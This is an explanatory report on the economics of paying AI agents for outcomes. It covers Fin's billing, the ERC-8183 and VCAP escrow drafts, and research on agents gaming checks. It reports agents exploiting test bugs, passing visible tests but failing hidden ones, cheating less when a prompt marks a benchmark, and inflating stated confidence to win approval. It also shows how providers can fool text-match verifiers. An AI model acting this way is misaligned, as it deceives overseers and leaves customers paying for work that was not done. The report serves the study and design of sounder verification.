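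Intercom and the business using Fin both gain from counting a customer's silence as success. The business pays nothing for conversations that visibly fail and doesn't have to employ anyone to judge the rest. At $20 an hour, five minutes spent reading a transcript costs $1.67, more than the business pays for the answer itself. Intercom gets paid for satisfied customers who don't bother to say so. If it could charge only for confirmed resolutions, it would have a reason to make Fin press customers for a thank-you, which would make those replies weaker evidence that customers were satisfied.

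The business bears the risk that a customer's silence doesn't mean the problem was solved. Intercom puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67%. Suppose a business has 1,000 conversations, of which 200 end in confirmed resolutions and 470 in assumed ones. It pays $663.30, or $0.99 per resolution, regardless of how many of the assumed resolutions were real. If Fin solved the problem in 80% of the assumed cases, the business paid about $1.15 per solved problem. If Fin solved only half of them, it paid about $1.52.

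Some of the billing rules are harder to justify. A business still pays if an employee spots a wrong answer and corrects it before the customer complains. Intercom told customers the opposite at an event in May 2025, then corrected itself in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025). The customer who had started the thread was "pretty shocked". A business can also pay when a customer has asked for a person, if Fin is set up to collect some details first and the customer gives up before providing them.

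Fin also screens sales leads. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the business's criteria and books a call or starts a trial, but $0.99 when Fin turns the prospect away. Intercom's own software therefore determines the price. The danger is smaller here, because a salesperson who takes the call will soon notice if the prospect is unsuitable.

Intercom does give businesses the means to check. They can see the confirmed and assumed resolution rates separately, along with a customer experience score from 1 to 5, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting*. Intercom's glossary entry *Autonomous Resolution* defines the term as a completed request in which, among other things, the agent "confirms resolution with the customer", which is a stricter standard than Intercom uses for billing.

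### Escrow under ERC-8183

A business that has used Fin for a year can compare its bills with the complaints it has received. Two AI agents that trade only once have no such history, so developers have proposed escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the work is done.

*ERC-8183*, a draft standard (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026), describes an escrow for Ethereum, a public blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. A program called a smart contract holds the money. A client creates a job, names an evaluator and sets an expiry date. Once the client and provider agree on a price, the client pays it into the contract. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file). From then on, only the evaluator can mark the job complete, which pays the provider,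 or reject it, which refunds the client.

The contract protects the provider from a client who tries to withdraw the money halfway through, but it doesn't check the work. An evaluator approves or rejects the work, and this can be a person, a program that runs tests, or the client. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide arbitrarily, and their draft includes no process for disputes. For valuable jobs, they recommend relying on the evaluator's reputation or requiring a deposit.

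Even an honest evaluator may have a financial reason to approve work. The sample code published with the draft lets the platform pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only for approved jobs. With a 2% fee on a $500 job, the evaluator earns $10 for approving the work and nothing for rejecting it. The draft doesn't require such a fee, and paying a flat fee for either verdict would avoid the problem.

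The expiry date, on the other hand, favours the client. If the evaluator doesn't decide in time, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the provider has submitted good work. A client who acts as evaluator can therefore avoid paying by doing nothing.

### Verification under VCAP

*VCAP* (Stone, 2026), short for Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols, describes the check in more detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The September 2026 version expires in March 2027.

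Under VCAP, a marketplace holds the buyer's money and asks a verifier to check the work. The verifier might be a program that opens web pages, a language model, a person or a combination. The standard request includes the address of a web page and can also specify which part of the page to read, a piece of text to look for, and whether to check that the page has changed. The verifier returns either a pass, which releases the money to the provider, or a fail, which refunds the buyer.

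The buyer can suggest what to check when offering the job, and the provider can suggest a page address and expected text when reporting delivery. Stone's draft has no rule for cases where their suggestions differ. The provider can also include an "auto-approve" flag in its delivery message, which has the marketplace skip automated verification and accept the provider's report that the work is done. The draft does not require the buyer to agree to this. An agent that uses the flag is much like one that wins approval by reporting high confidence in its own work.

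Other VCAP rules are more cautious. If the verifier does not answer within a set time (30 minutes by default), the marketplace must keep holding the money until a human reviewer decides. Neither party gains from a delay, unlike under ERC-8183's automatic refund. VCAP also stops a provider from resubmitting work for the same payment until it passes, because the marketplace must return the first result each time.

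If a check quickly produces the wrong answer, the human reviewer sees it only if somebody contests it. Stone requires marketplaces to have a process for contested results but leaves the details to them. Once the marketplace has released the money, the escrow can't take it back.

### What a passed check proves

A pass under either system can rest on several kinds of evidence, each of which supports a narrow conclusion.

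| Evidence | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| A text match | The expected words are on the page | The words are true |
| A changed page | The page differs from an earlier version | The change is the one the buyer ordered |
| A hash of the file | This is the file the provider submitted | The file is any good |
| A verifier's signature | The holder of the verifier's key gave this verdict | The verdict is right |
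| An ERC-8183 completion | The evaluator's address approved the job | The evaluator looked at the work |

VCAP's text match ignores capitalization and accepts the expected text anywhere on the page, even inside another word. A search for "complete" would succeed on a page that says "Incomplete". For the merged customer lists, a search for "no duplicates found" would succeed on any page with that phrase, whatever the file contained.

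The verifier's signature covers the verdict, the job it belongs to, the time and a hash of the evidence. Anyone with the verifier's public key can confirm that nobody has altered these since the verifier signed them. This helps if a marketplace later disputes what the verifier reported, but the signature is equally valid if the verifier checked the wrong page.

Suppose providers deliver 100 jobs, of which 80 are good. A text match passes all 80 and two of the bad ones, so about 98% of the jobs that pass are good. With the $10 gain and $90 loss used earlier, the company makes $620. The marketplace forwards the buyer's hints to providers with the job offer, so providers can learn which words the verifier checks for. If all 20 bad jobs include those words, every job passes, the verifier's signature on every verdict is still valid, and the company loses $1,000.

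### When the provider and the evaluator are the same party

A dishonest provider that controls the evaluator can get bad work approved without having to deceive it. A contributor from RNWY, a company that scores the trustworthiness of AI agents, raised this problem in *ERC-8210*, a forum thread about a companion proposal to ERC-8183. In the contributor's example, an agent takes a $10,000 job and does worthless work. The evaluator approves it because the same person owns both addresses. The contract pays out, and the public record shows a successfully completed job. Crapis and colleagues recommend that reputation systems count a completed job in the provider's favour, so the fraud could help the provider win more work.

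A client who acts as evaluator can also reject good work and get the money back, and the provider has no way to appeal.

Developers discussed several remedies in the *ERC-8183* thread. A contract can easily require the provider and evaluator to have different addresses, but it can't check whether different people control them. One proposal would therefore make evaluators deposit a stake, which they lose if they judge badly. One developer pointed out that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. If a cheat gains G, keeps it even when caught, and has a probability q of losing the stake, the stake must be more than G/q. For a $10,000 gain and a 20% chance of losing the stake, it must be more than $50,000. In the RNWY example, the client knows that the work is worthless, but the contract has no way to record a complaint, so q may be close to zero, in which case no realistic stake would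 be enough.

Another remedy is to draw the evaluator at random from everyone who has deposited a stake, with better odds for larger stakes. New evaluators become eligible after 24 hours. The random draw prevents clients from appointing themselves, and a provider that secretly controls 10% of the total stake would evaluate only about one in ten of its own jobs.

In the developers' trial run, however, the system drew the evaluator when the client paid, before the provider submitted anything. A provider with 10% of the stake could do honest work on nine jobs and send rubbish on the tenth, when it knew its own evaluator would judge it. Drawing the evaluator after the provider submits would make this much riskier, because an independent evaluator would see the rubbish nine times out of ten.

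Third-party verifiers are a simpler answer. Stone notes that a marketplace that also runs the verifier has a conflict of interest, and recommends, but does not require, letting the buyer and provider agree on an outside verifier. This works only if the outside verifier is independent, and checking that again requires identifying who controls an address.

The ERC-8210 proposal would compensate clients after a loss. The provider locks up some of its own money against a job, and an independent "resolver" can award it to a client who makes a valid claim. But the proposal's author conceded in the thread that the current draft doesn't cover claims on jobs already marked complete, such as the job in the RNWY example, and suggested extending the rules to include them.

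RNWY's approach is to look for signs that two addresses have the same owner, such as money from the same source. It sells this analysis, so it benefits if the problem seems serious, but its figures suggest that reputation is a weak defence. One agent had 1,520 reviews, and 99.7% of its reviewers used accounts created on the day they posted.

The ERC-8210 thread also contains a draft format for reporting verdicts with a confidence score, which VCAP's pass-or-fail message lacks. In the draft's example, two language models have confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.91, a rule-based scanner has a score of 1.0, and the overall score is 0.92. The format does not specify how to combine the scores or require anyone to compare them with outcomes. One contributor suggested that resolvers could publish the confidence threshold they use. Without evidence that the scores are calibrated, clients could learn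 little from the threshold about how often the verdicts are right.

### How often agents pass checks without doing the work

The best evidence on how often passing work is bad comes from tests of coding agents, because researchers can run a second check that the agent hasn't seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, each covering a single feature, which the agents could run as they worked. The researchers then ran hidden tests that used several features together, as a real user would. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the specification, and a reference program for each task passed both sets.

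Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of the same programs failed hidden ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap tended to grow with the length of the reference program, though length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length.

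In one run, selecting on the visible score made the result worse. The agent had written a program that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure rejected it for one that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Similarly, the worst output of Gans's language model earned the highest reward.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which usually means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Their inspection suggests that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. The hidden tests were also harder, so part of the gap would probably exist even if the agents had never seen the visible tests. The study is therefore stronger evidence that passing tests overstates quality than that optimising for the tests reduced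 it, though a company that pays for a program that doesn't work loses money in both cases.

Improving the visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on a compiler task. More capable models had smaller gaps, and developers have since released stronger models than the ones in the study, so current gaps may be smaller.

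Deliberate cheating was a bigger problem when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR did not publish the rate, but it showed how much the result depends on how cheating is treated.

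| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates reliable and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. A company that pays whenever an agent passes a test counts every undetected cheat as a success, as in the last row.

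More recent figures show large differences between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column uses the earlier gain of $10 and loss of $90, and assumes that every cheat passes the check and all other work is good.

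| Model | Runs with cheating | Average result per job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $9.20 gain |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | $8.90 gain |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $5.90 gain |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | $5.90 gain |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $2.00 gain |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $8.60 loss |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $40.90 loss |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $52.80 loss |

If these rates carried over to paid work, the choice of model alone could determine whether it makes sense to pay without opening the file, but there is some reason to doubt that they do. In an experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same change barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went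 from 57% to 53%. A model that cheats less when it recognises a test will look more honest in tests than it is in ordinary use.

These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but peralice's wider set of tests also gave different cheating rates from Gray Swan's, averaging about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. The rate evidently depends on the scenarios as well as the model.

### Losses in live use

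Very little is known about how much money companies lose by paying for work that passed a check but wasn't done. The evaluator trial in the ERC-8183 thread ran on a test network, where the developers gave evaluators free tokens to stake. It therefore shows that the software works, but not how people behave when they could lose real money.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, from sources such as software bug reports and online forums. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories and labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking. Across all categories, it rated 121 incidents as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the jobs that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They also leave out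 failures that nobody noticed, which are the ones a weak check is most likely to let through.

A business can estimate its own losses by checking a random sample of the work it has paid for. Fin's customers can do this because Intercom lets them look up every conversation that led to a charge.

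## AI agents that report their confidence to win approval

A business can encourage an agent to report its confidence honestly by checking a sample of finished jobs, comparing each result with the confidence the agent stated before it, and rewarding accurate reports. But if the same number also decides whether the agent gets paid or may act without asking, the agent can gain more from a false report than it loses in the penalty. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) calculate when this happens in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. Their examples include a coding agent that states 92% confidence before changing a program and a self-driving car that states 0.96 before changing lane.

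### How the Brier score rewards honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. A common example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. It penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

Let p be the true chance that a job succeeds, and r the confidence that the agent reports. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the job succeeds and r² if it fails, so the expected penalty is

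p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the job. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when the agent reports r = p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. An agent with a 70% chance of success expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, and 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

Squaring the gap between report and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the gap itself, the same agent would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

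A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest report earns a higher expected score than any dishonest one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that a flat payment of $5 is proper, because lying gains nothing, but gives no reason to be accurate. The Brier score is strictly proper.

### When a higher number wins approval

Suppose the agent also benefits when an overseer approves its work. In Lovén and colleagues' model, its expected payoff from reporting r is

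−w_C (r − p)² + w_A R q(r).

Here w_C is the weight on accuracy and w_A is the weight on approval. R is the reward for the task, between 0 and 1, which the agent receives only if the overseer approves. The overseer approves a report of r with probability q(r). The formula leaves out p(1 − p) because it is the same for every report.

With a sharp threshold, the overseer approves every report of at least r_min and nothing below it. An agent whose true chance is below the threshold has two sensible choices. It can report p and get a payoff of zero, or it can report exactly r_min, which costs w_C (r_min − p)² and gains w_A R. A report between the two brings a penalty without approval, and a report above r_min brings a larger penalty for the same approval. Exaggerating therefore pays when

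w_A R > w_C (r_min − p)².

With w_C = 1, w_A R = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, the agent exaggerates when 0.9 − p is less than √0.1, or about 0.32. It reports 90% for every job whose true chance of success is between about 58% and 90%. A job with a 60% chance is therefore reported as 90%, while the agent still reports 57% for a job with a 57% chance.

If the true chances are spread evenly, jobs reported at exactly 90% succeed only 74% of the time. With the usual $10 gain and $90 loss, the company with the customer lists would lose about $16 per job on average. A heavier accuracy penalty shrinks the range of exaggerated jobs but never eliminates it. Multiplying w_C by 10 narrows the range to 80–90%, and multiplying w_C by 100 narrows it to about 87–90%.

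Approval can also become gradually more likely as the report rises. Raising the report then increases the penalty at a rate of 2w_C (r − p) and the expected benefit at a rate of w_A R q′(r), where q′ is the slope of the approval probability. The best report is where these rates are equal. When the benefit is small, this gives

r ≈ p + (w_A R / 2w_C) × q′(p).

Suppose the approval probability rises steadily from 0 at a report of 40% to 1 at a report of 90%, a slope of 2. With the same weights, the agent reports a 60% job as 70%. An overseer who knows the weights can recover the 60% from the 70%. The overseer can't do this under the sharp threshold, because a report of 90% can correspond to any true confidence from 58% to 90%.

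A different scoring rule changes how much an agent exaggerates its confidence but can't prevent the exaggeration. Lovén and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule stops being proper whenever the chance of a worthwhile approval depends on the report.

### Setting the threshold to allow for exaggeration

An overseer can still sort jobs correctly by raising the threshold far enough. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that under the Brier score the right threshold is

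p_min + √(w_A R / w_C),

where p_min is the lowest true chance the overseer wants to approve. In their example, p_min is 0.4 and w_A R / w_C is 0.09, so the threshold is 0.7. An agent with a 45% chance will claim 70%, because this costs it about 0.06 and gains 0.09. An agent with a 35% chance won't, because the same claim would cost it about 0.12. The overseer approves exactly the jobs it wants, even though every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% has exaggerated.

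The threshold doesn't have to be sharp. In the same example, the approval probability could rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.70. If the slope is gentler, agents whose true confidence is just above 40% report less than the level that guarantees approval, and the overseer rejects some of them. The loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope, so it is tiny when the slope is only slightly too gentle.

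This solution fails for the company with the customer lists. It wants to approve jobs with a chance of at least 90%, and adding 0.32 to 0.9 gives a threshold above 1, which no report can reach. With a threshold of 1, it would still approve every job with a chance above about 68%. The company would have to make the accuracy penalty at least ten times heavier. The right threshold would be exactly 1 at ten times the current penalty and 0.95 at forty times.

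Raising the threshold works in this model because the agent is penalized for a false report once the outcome is known. It doesn't work against providers who can fake a score without penalty. The overseer must know what approval is worth to the agent, and if that value varies from job to job, a single threshold may not sort all the jobs correctly. Anyone else who relies on the reports, for example to set the price of insurance, will still see 70% on jobs with a 45% chance of success.

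### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

The trilemma in the title of Lovén and colleagues' paper is that an agent can't be fully helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once if some tasks are too hard for it. A fully helpful agent always chooses the action with the highest task reward. A fully calibrated agent reports its true chance of success on every task, which is stricter than being right on average. A fully autonomous agent gets approval every time.

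The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent has all three properties, and that on some job the most useful action has a true chance below the threshold. The agent chooses that action because it is helpful, and reports the true chance because it is calibrated. The reported chance is below the threshold, so the overseer doesn't approve the action, and the agent isn't fully autonomous.

Under a sharp threshold, an agent can have any two of the three, but not all three. Suppose an agent has to merge two messy customer lists and the threshold is 0.9. The most useful method, which also catches misspelt duplicates, has a 70% chance of working.

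| What the agent keeps | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and calibration | Chooses the full merge, reports 70% and leaves the decision to a person | Autonomy |
| Helpfulness and autonomy | Chooses the full merge and reports 90% | Calibration |
| Calibration and autonomy | Removes only exact duplicates, which has a 97% chance of working, and reports 97% | Helpfulness |

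The last option requires an easier version of the job that is reliable enough to pass. Without one, the agent can only decline.

The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because a threshold exists to stop some jobs, and an honest agent that attempts those jobs can't get them all approved. The proof doesn't depend on the agent wanting approval, but that wish determines which property the agent is likely to give up. The inflation condition is therefore the more informative result.

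Full autonomy is also probably undesirable. The company loses money on jobs below its threshold, so it would rather have a person look at the 70% merge. Lovén and colleagues call the trilemma a trade-off, "not a catastrophic failure", and suggest different balances for different settings. An overconfident agent may be tolerable on a programmer's own computer, where mistakes do little damage, but they recommend giving up autonomy on shared systems.

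### The same confidence for every job

The impossibility does not hold under the usual, weaker definition of calibration, which compares stated confidence with success rates across many jobs. Suppose half of an agent's jobs have a 99% chance of success and the other half have an 83% chance. The agent reports the average, 91%, for all of them. About 91% of the jobs succeed, so the agent passes a standard calibration test. It also attempts the most useful version of every job and gets every job approved.

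As with the evaluator that gave every job 0.7, the reports don't help the company choose which jobs to pay for. It earns an average of $1 per job by paying for all of them, because the 99% jobs make $9 each and the 83% jobs lose $7 each. If it could tell them apart and paid only for the better half, it would earn $4.50 per job offered.

Lovén and colleagues accept this point, so they use the stricter definition. An agent rewarded according to the Brier score would not report 91% for every job, because it can get every job approved at a lower penalty by reporting 99% for the easy jobs and 90% for the hard ones. But those reports would fail a calibration test, since jobs reported at 90% would succeed only 83% of the time. Replacing the Brier score with a calibration test could therefore make the uninformative 91% reports more attractive to the agent.

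### The experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested the payoff formula on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model that anyone can download. They gave it 100 tasks with checkable answers: 40 in arithmetic, 30 in factual knowledge and 30 in programming. The model answered each task 32 times in each of five batches, giving 16,000 answers in all.

For each task, a selection program then scored the candidate answers and kept the one with the highest total. It subtracted a Brier penalty for the gap between confidence and correctness, and added a bonus if the confidence reached the threshold. The 540 configurations covered every combination of six candidate counts (from 1 to 32), six bonus sizes (from zero to four times the weight on accuracy), three thresholds (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and the five batches.

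Without a bonus, choosing among 32 candidates halved the average Brier penalty, from about 0.55 to 0.27. The largest bonus raised the penalty to about 0.39, an increase of 41%. This is a large effect, 1.1 times the standard deviation of the differences between tasks. The bonus cancelled only about two-fifths of the improvement, so the selected answers still had a lower penalty than unselected ones.

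As predicted, the bonus also led the model to exaggerate its confidence. On tasks where the model's success rate was below the 0.7 threshold, 65.8% of selected answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection. Exaggeration increased with the bonus and levelled off once the bonus weight matched the accuracy weight. When the program picked answers at random, the bonus had no effect on calibration, and 19.2% of answers had confidence just above the threshold.

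Lovén and colleagues repeated the full experiment on two other small models and found the same five effects. They used Yi 9B, a reserve choice, after Mistral 7B failed a planned check on whether a program could read its answers.

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Yi 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a success rate below 0.7 (of 100) | 72 | 61 | 88 |
| Increase in Brier penalty from the bonus, in standard deviations | 1.10 | 0.76 | 1.06 |
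| Trend towards more exaggeration with a larger bonus (z-score) | 3.76 | 2.76 | 2.71 |
| Extra answers just above the 0.7 threshold (z-score) | 30.2 | 26.4 | 14.9 |

A z-score above about 2 would rarely occur by chance, but the large figures in the last row overstate the evidence because they were calculated as if repeated uses of the same answers were independent. The biggest effect in the study is the least useful because it mostly shows that Qwen was already overconfident on hard tasks. Qwen's exaggeration was 5.35 standard deviations greater on tasks below the threshold than on tasks above it, but the difference was 6.47 when the program chose at random.

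The main limitation is that the selection program maximised the payoff formula directly, so it was bound to pick answers just above the threshold if the candidates included them and the formula favoured them. The experiment therefore confirms that real answers vary enough for the effect to appear, but it doesn't show that a model learns to exaggerate. The model also didn't choose the confidence it reported, which was calculated as the geometric mean of the probabilities it had assigned to each piece of text in its answer. The researchers had first tried asking the model to state its confidence, but 93% of the selected answers had a stated confidence of 100% and the rest had 95%, whether or not they were correct.

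The clustering just above the threshold also depends on how the program selects answers. In another version, the program preferred higher confidence among the answers that passed. Calibration still got worse, but at the two lower thresholds the selected answers moved towards the top of the confidence scale and the cluster disappeared. The researchers disclose that they revised their planned tests for two of the five predictions.

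The program could apply the accuracy penalty only because it had the correct answers. In another test, the researchers replaced the correct answers with the model's own estimate of its expected error. The program then chose answers with an average confidence of 96%, and the Brier penalty rose to 0.60, which was worse than with no selection. A proper scoring rule works only if someone verifies what the agent delivered on at least some of the jobs.

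### Exaggeration without deliberation

Lovén and colleagues present their formula as a description of what training rewards. If reports just above the threshold earn the most, training makes such reports more common. The formula therefore applies whether or not the agent knows its true chance of success and decides to lie.

If an agent starts out honest, with reports that vary randomly around the true chance in a bell curve, training that reinforces successful reports will still push its average report upwards. The Brier score penalizes a report that is 0.1 too high as much as one that is 0.1 too low, but the high one is more likely to win approval.

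This argument depends on the reports varying symmetrically. Real reports can't go below 0 or above 1, and Lovén and colleagues give an example with this limit in which training pushes the average down instead. An agent facing a sharp threshold can also keep reporting honestly if it never happens to try a report high enough to reach it. In the experiment, the researchers set the reward for winning approval themselves, but for a deployed agent, someone would have to estimate how much its training rewarded this.

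If training has no accuracy penalty, w_C is zero and nothing in the formula limits exaggeration. Lovén and colleagues put ordinary training on human preferences in this category, since people tend to prefer answers that sound confident. They treat the resulting overconfidence as a plain Goodhart effect, which better data could reduce. Adding an accuracy penalty limits the exaggeration, but accuracy and approval still conflict.

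### Forecasts that decide what gets tested

Research on forecasting had already found that a scoring rule can fail when people act on the forecast. According to *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a decision-maker who relies on one forecaster's predictions can't always take the best available action.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. In the current forecast, solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind has a two-fifths chance. The last expert consulted agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The company pays experts for improving the forecast, but it can score only the forecast for the investment it makes.

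If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert scores zero for not having improved the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect a score of 2/9 for the correction. The company makes the worse investment, and nobody tests the false claim about wind.

Unlike an agent seeking approval, this expert doesn't care which investment the company makes. Its incentive to lie comes entirely from the missing outcome. Lovén and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent receives an accuracy score on every job, including those the overseer blocks. That assumption is reasonable if the agent has already merged the lists and only payment is in question. But if the overseer stops the agent from acting, there may be no outcome to score.

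If blocked jobs get no score, the agent's incentive to exaggerate depends on whether the score is a penalty or a reward, a difference that wouldn't matter in ordinary forecasting. With w_C still at 1, w_A R at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.9, suppose first that the score is a pure penalty. The agent avoids the penalty when a job is blocked, so it exaggerates only when the true chance of success is between about 89% and 90%. If the agent instead gets 1 minus the squared gap, it gets nothing for a blocked job. It then does best by claiming 90% for every job below the threshold, including jobs that are certain to fail.

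### Randomised decisions, shares and charges

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing its score by that chance. If the company picks solar 5% of the time, it multiplies the solar score by 20 when it does. The expected score is then the same as if the company had tried both options, so experts do best by forecasting honestly. But the company must sometimes make an investment it believes is worse, and experts' pay varies more.

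An overseer could similarly approve a random 5% of jobs below the threshold to see how they turn out. This would fill in the missing outcomes, but the agent would still have an incentive to report high confidence, because a report of 90% would raise its chance of approval from 5% to 100%.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on their forecasts of observable proxies for each option's consequences. The score no longer depends on the decision, so the decision-maker can always choose the best option. The quality of that choice depends on how well the proxies predict the consequences.

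The expert's pay can also follow the client's gains and losses. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert whose recommendation the client always follows. If the client bases pay on the Brier score, the expert does better by recommending a project certain to fail than a good one with uncertain results, because the failure is easier to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payment schemes without this flaw amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. These schemes can reward an honest estimate of the project's average value, but not honest estimates of other details, such as how much the result might vary.

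With a 1% share in the customer-list job, an agent would gain 10 cents if the merge is good and lose 90 cents if it is bad. It would benefit from approval only if its chance of success were above 90%, which is also the company's threshold. If the agent also valued approval itself at 5 cents, it would seek approval whenever that chance was above 85%. The share therefore has to be large compared with the value the agent places on approval itself.

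Another option is to cancel the extra value an agent gets from approval. Chen and colleagues credit Boutilier, who wrote *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), with rules that compensate experts when a decision goes against their interests. Lovén and Tarkoma show that, in their model, honest reporting requires both a proper score and a charge for approval equal to its value to the agent. A company can charge a provider money, but an incentive that comes from training may be hard to quantify.

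### Commitment and separate roles

Lovén and colleagues suggest two other solutions, both of which give up the agent's autonomy on the hard jobs. One is commitment, which means that before the agent reports anything, the overseer decides which kinds of job it may do alone and commits to passing the rest to a person or a more capable system. For example, the company might let the agent merge lists that share a customer number and send all other lists to a clerk. This preserves helpfulness if the clerk is competent.

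Even with commitment, approval for the permitted jobs still depends on a report that the agent has a reason to exaggerate, so Lovén and colleagues assume that something outside the model blocks false reports. They don't specify how this would work, and detecting a small exaggeration would require data from many jobs. A simpler version would let the agent do the permitted jobs regardless of the confidence it reports. This would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but also the ability to stop individual bad jobs.

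The other proposed solution is to have one system do the job and another, called the critic, report the confidence. The critic is trained only for accuracy, so its w_A is zero and an honest report is its best choice. A fee paid only for approvals, as in the ERC-8183 sample code, would undo this separation.

The critic also needs as much information about the job as the system that did it had. If its estimates are slightly wrong, it will approve some jobs just below the threshold. Lovén and colleagues calculate that the number of wrongly approved jobs grows in proportion to the critic's typical error, whereas the added Brier penalty grows with the square of that error. A critic with an excellent average score can therefore still approve a significant number of bad jobs. For example, cutting the typical error from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces the added penalty by three-quarters but the number of wrongly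 approved jobs by only about half.

Separating the critic from the acting system removes the critic's incentive to exaggerate. But if training rewards the acting system for winning approval, that system can still learn to produce work that looks better to the critic than it is.

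## Training language models on their own confidence

Some developers train a language model without an outside critic by rewarding it for being confident in its own answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, instead gives the model problems with known answers and makes responses that match them more likely. When confidence is the reward, training never checks whether a response is right, which corresponds to an accuracy penalty of zero in Lovén and colleagues' formula.

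Developers train language models on their own confidence mainly because correct answers are expensive to obtain. In cybersecurity, finance and medicine, confidentiality and legal liability restrict the data, and only costly experts can label it, as Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Less Data Approximates More*. Confidence costs almost nothing to measure, and language models tend to be less confident on problems they can't solve. If a model answers a question several times, its most confident response is therefore more likely to be correct than one picked at random.

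That is a statistical regularity, and training on it applies the kind of pressure Goodhart warned about. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early measurement of the effect. It used a learned stand-in for human judgement as the reward. As training continued, the stand-in's score kept rising, while quality as judged by a more trusted model rose and then fell.

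### Three rewards that need no correct answers

Two of the main rewards measure how concentrated a language model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) are.

Self-certainty is the average distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform guess. For a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

−(1/nV) × Σ ln(V × p),

where the sum covers the probability p of every vocabulary token at every position. Token entropy measures uncertainty, and is −Σ p ln p at each position. The reward is the average entropy with a minus sign, so it is highest when the model is certain.

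A vocabulary of only two tokens shows how the two rewards differ.

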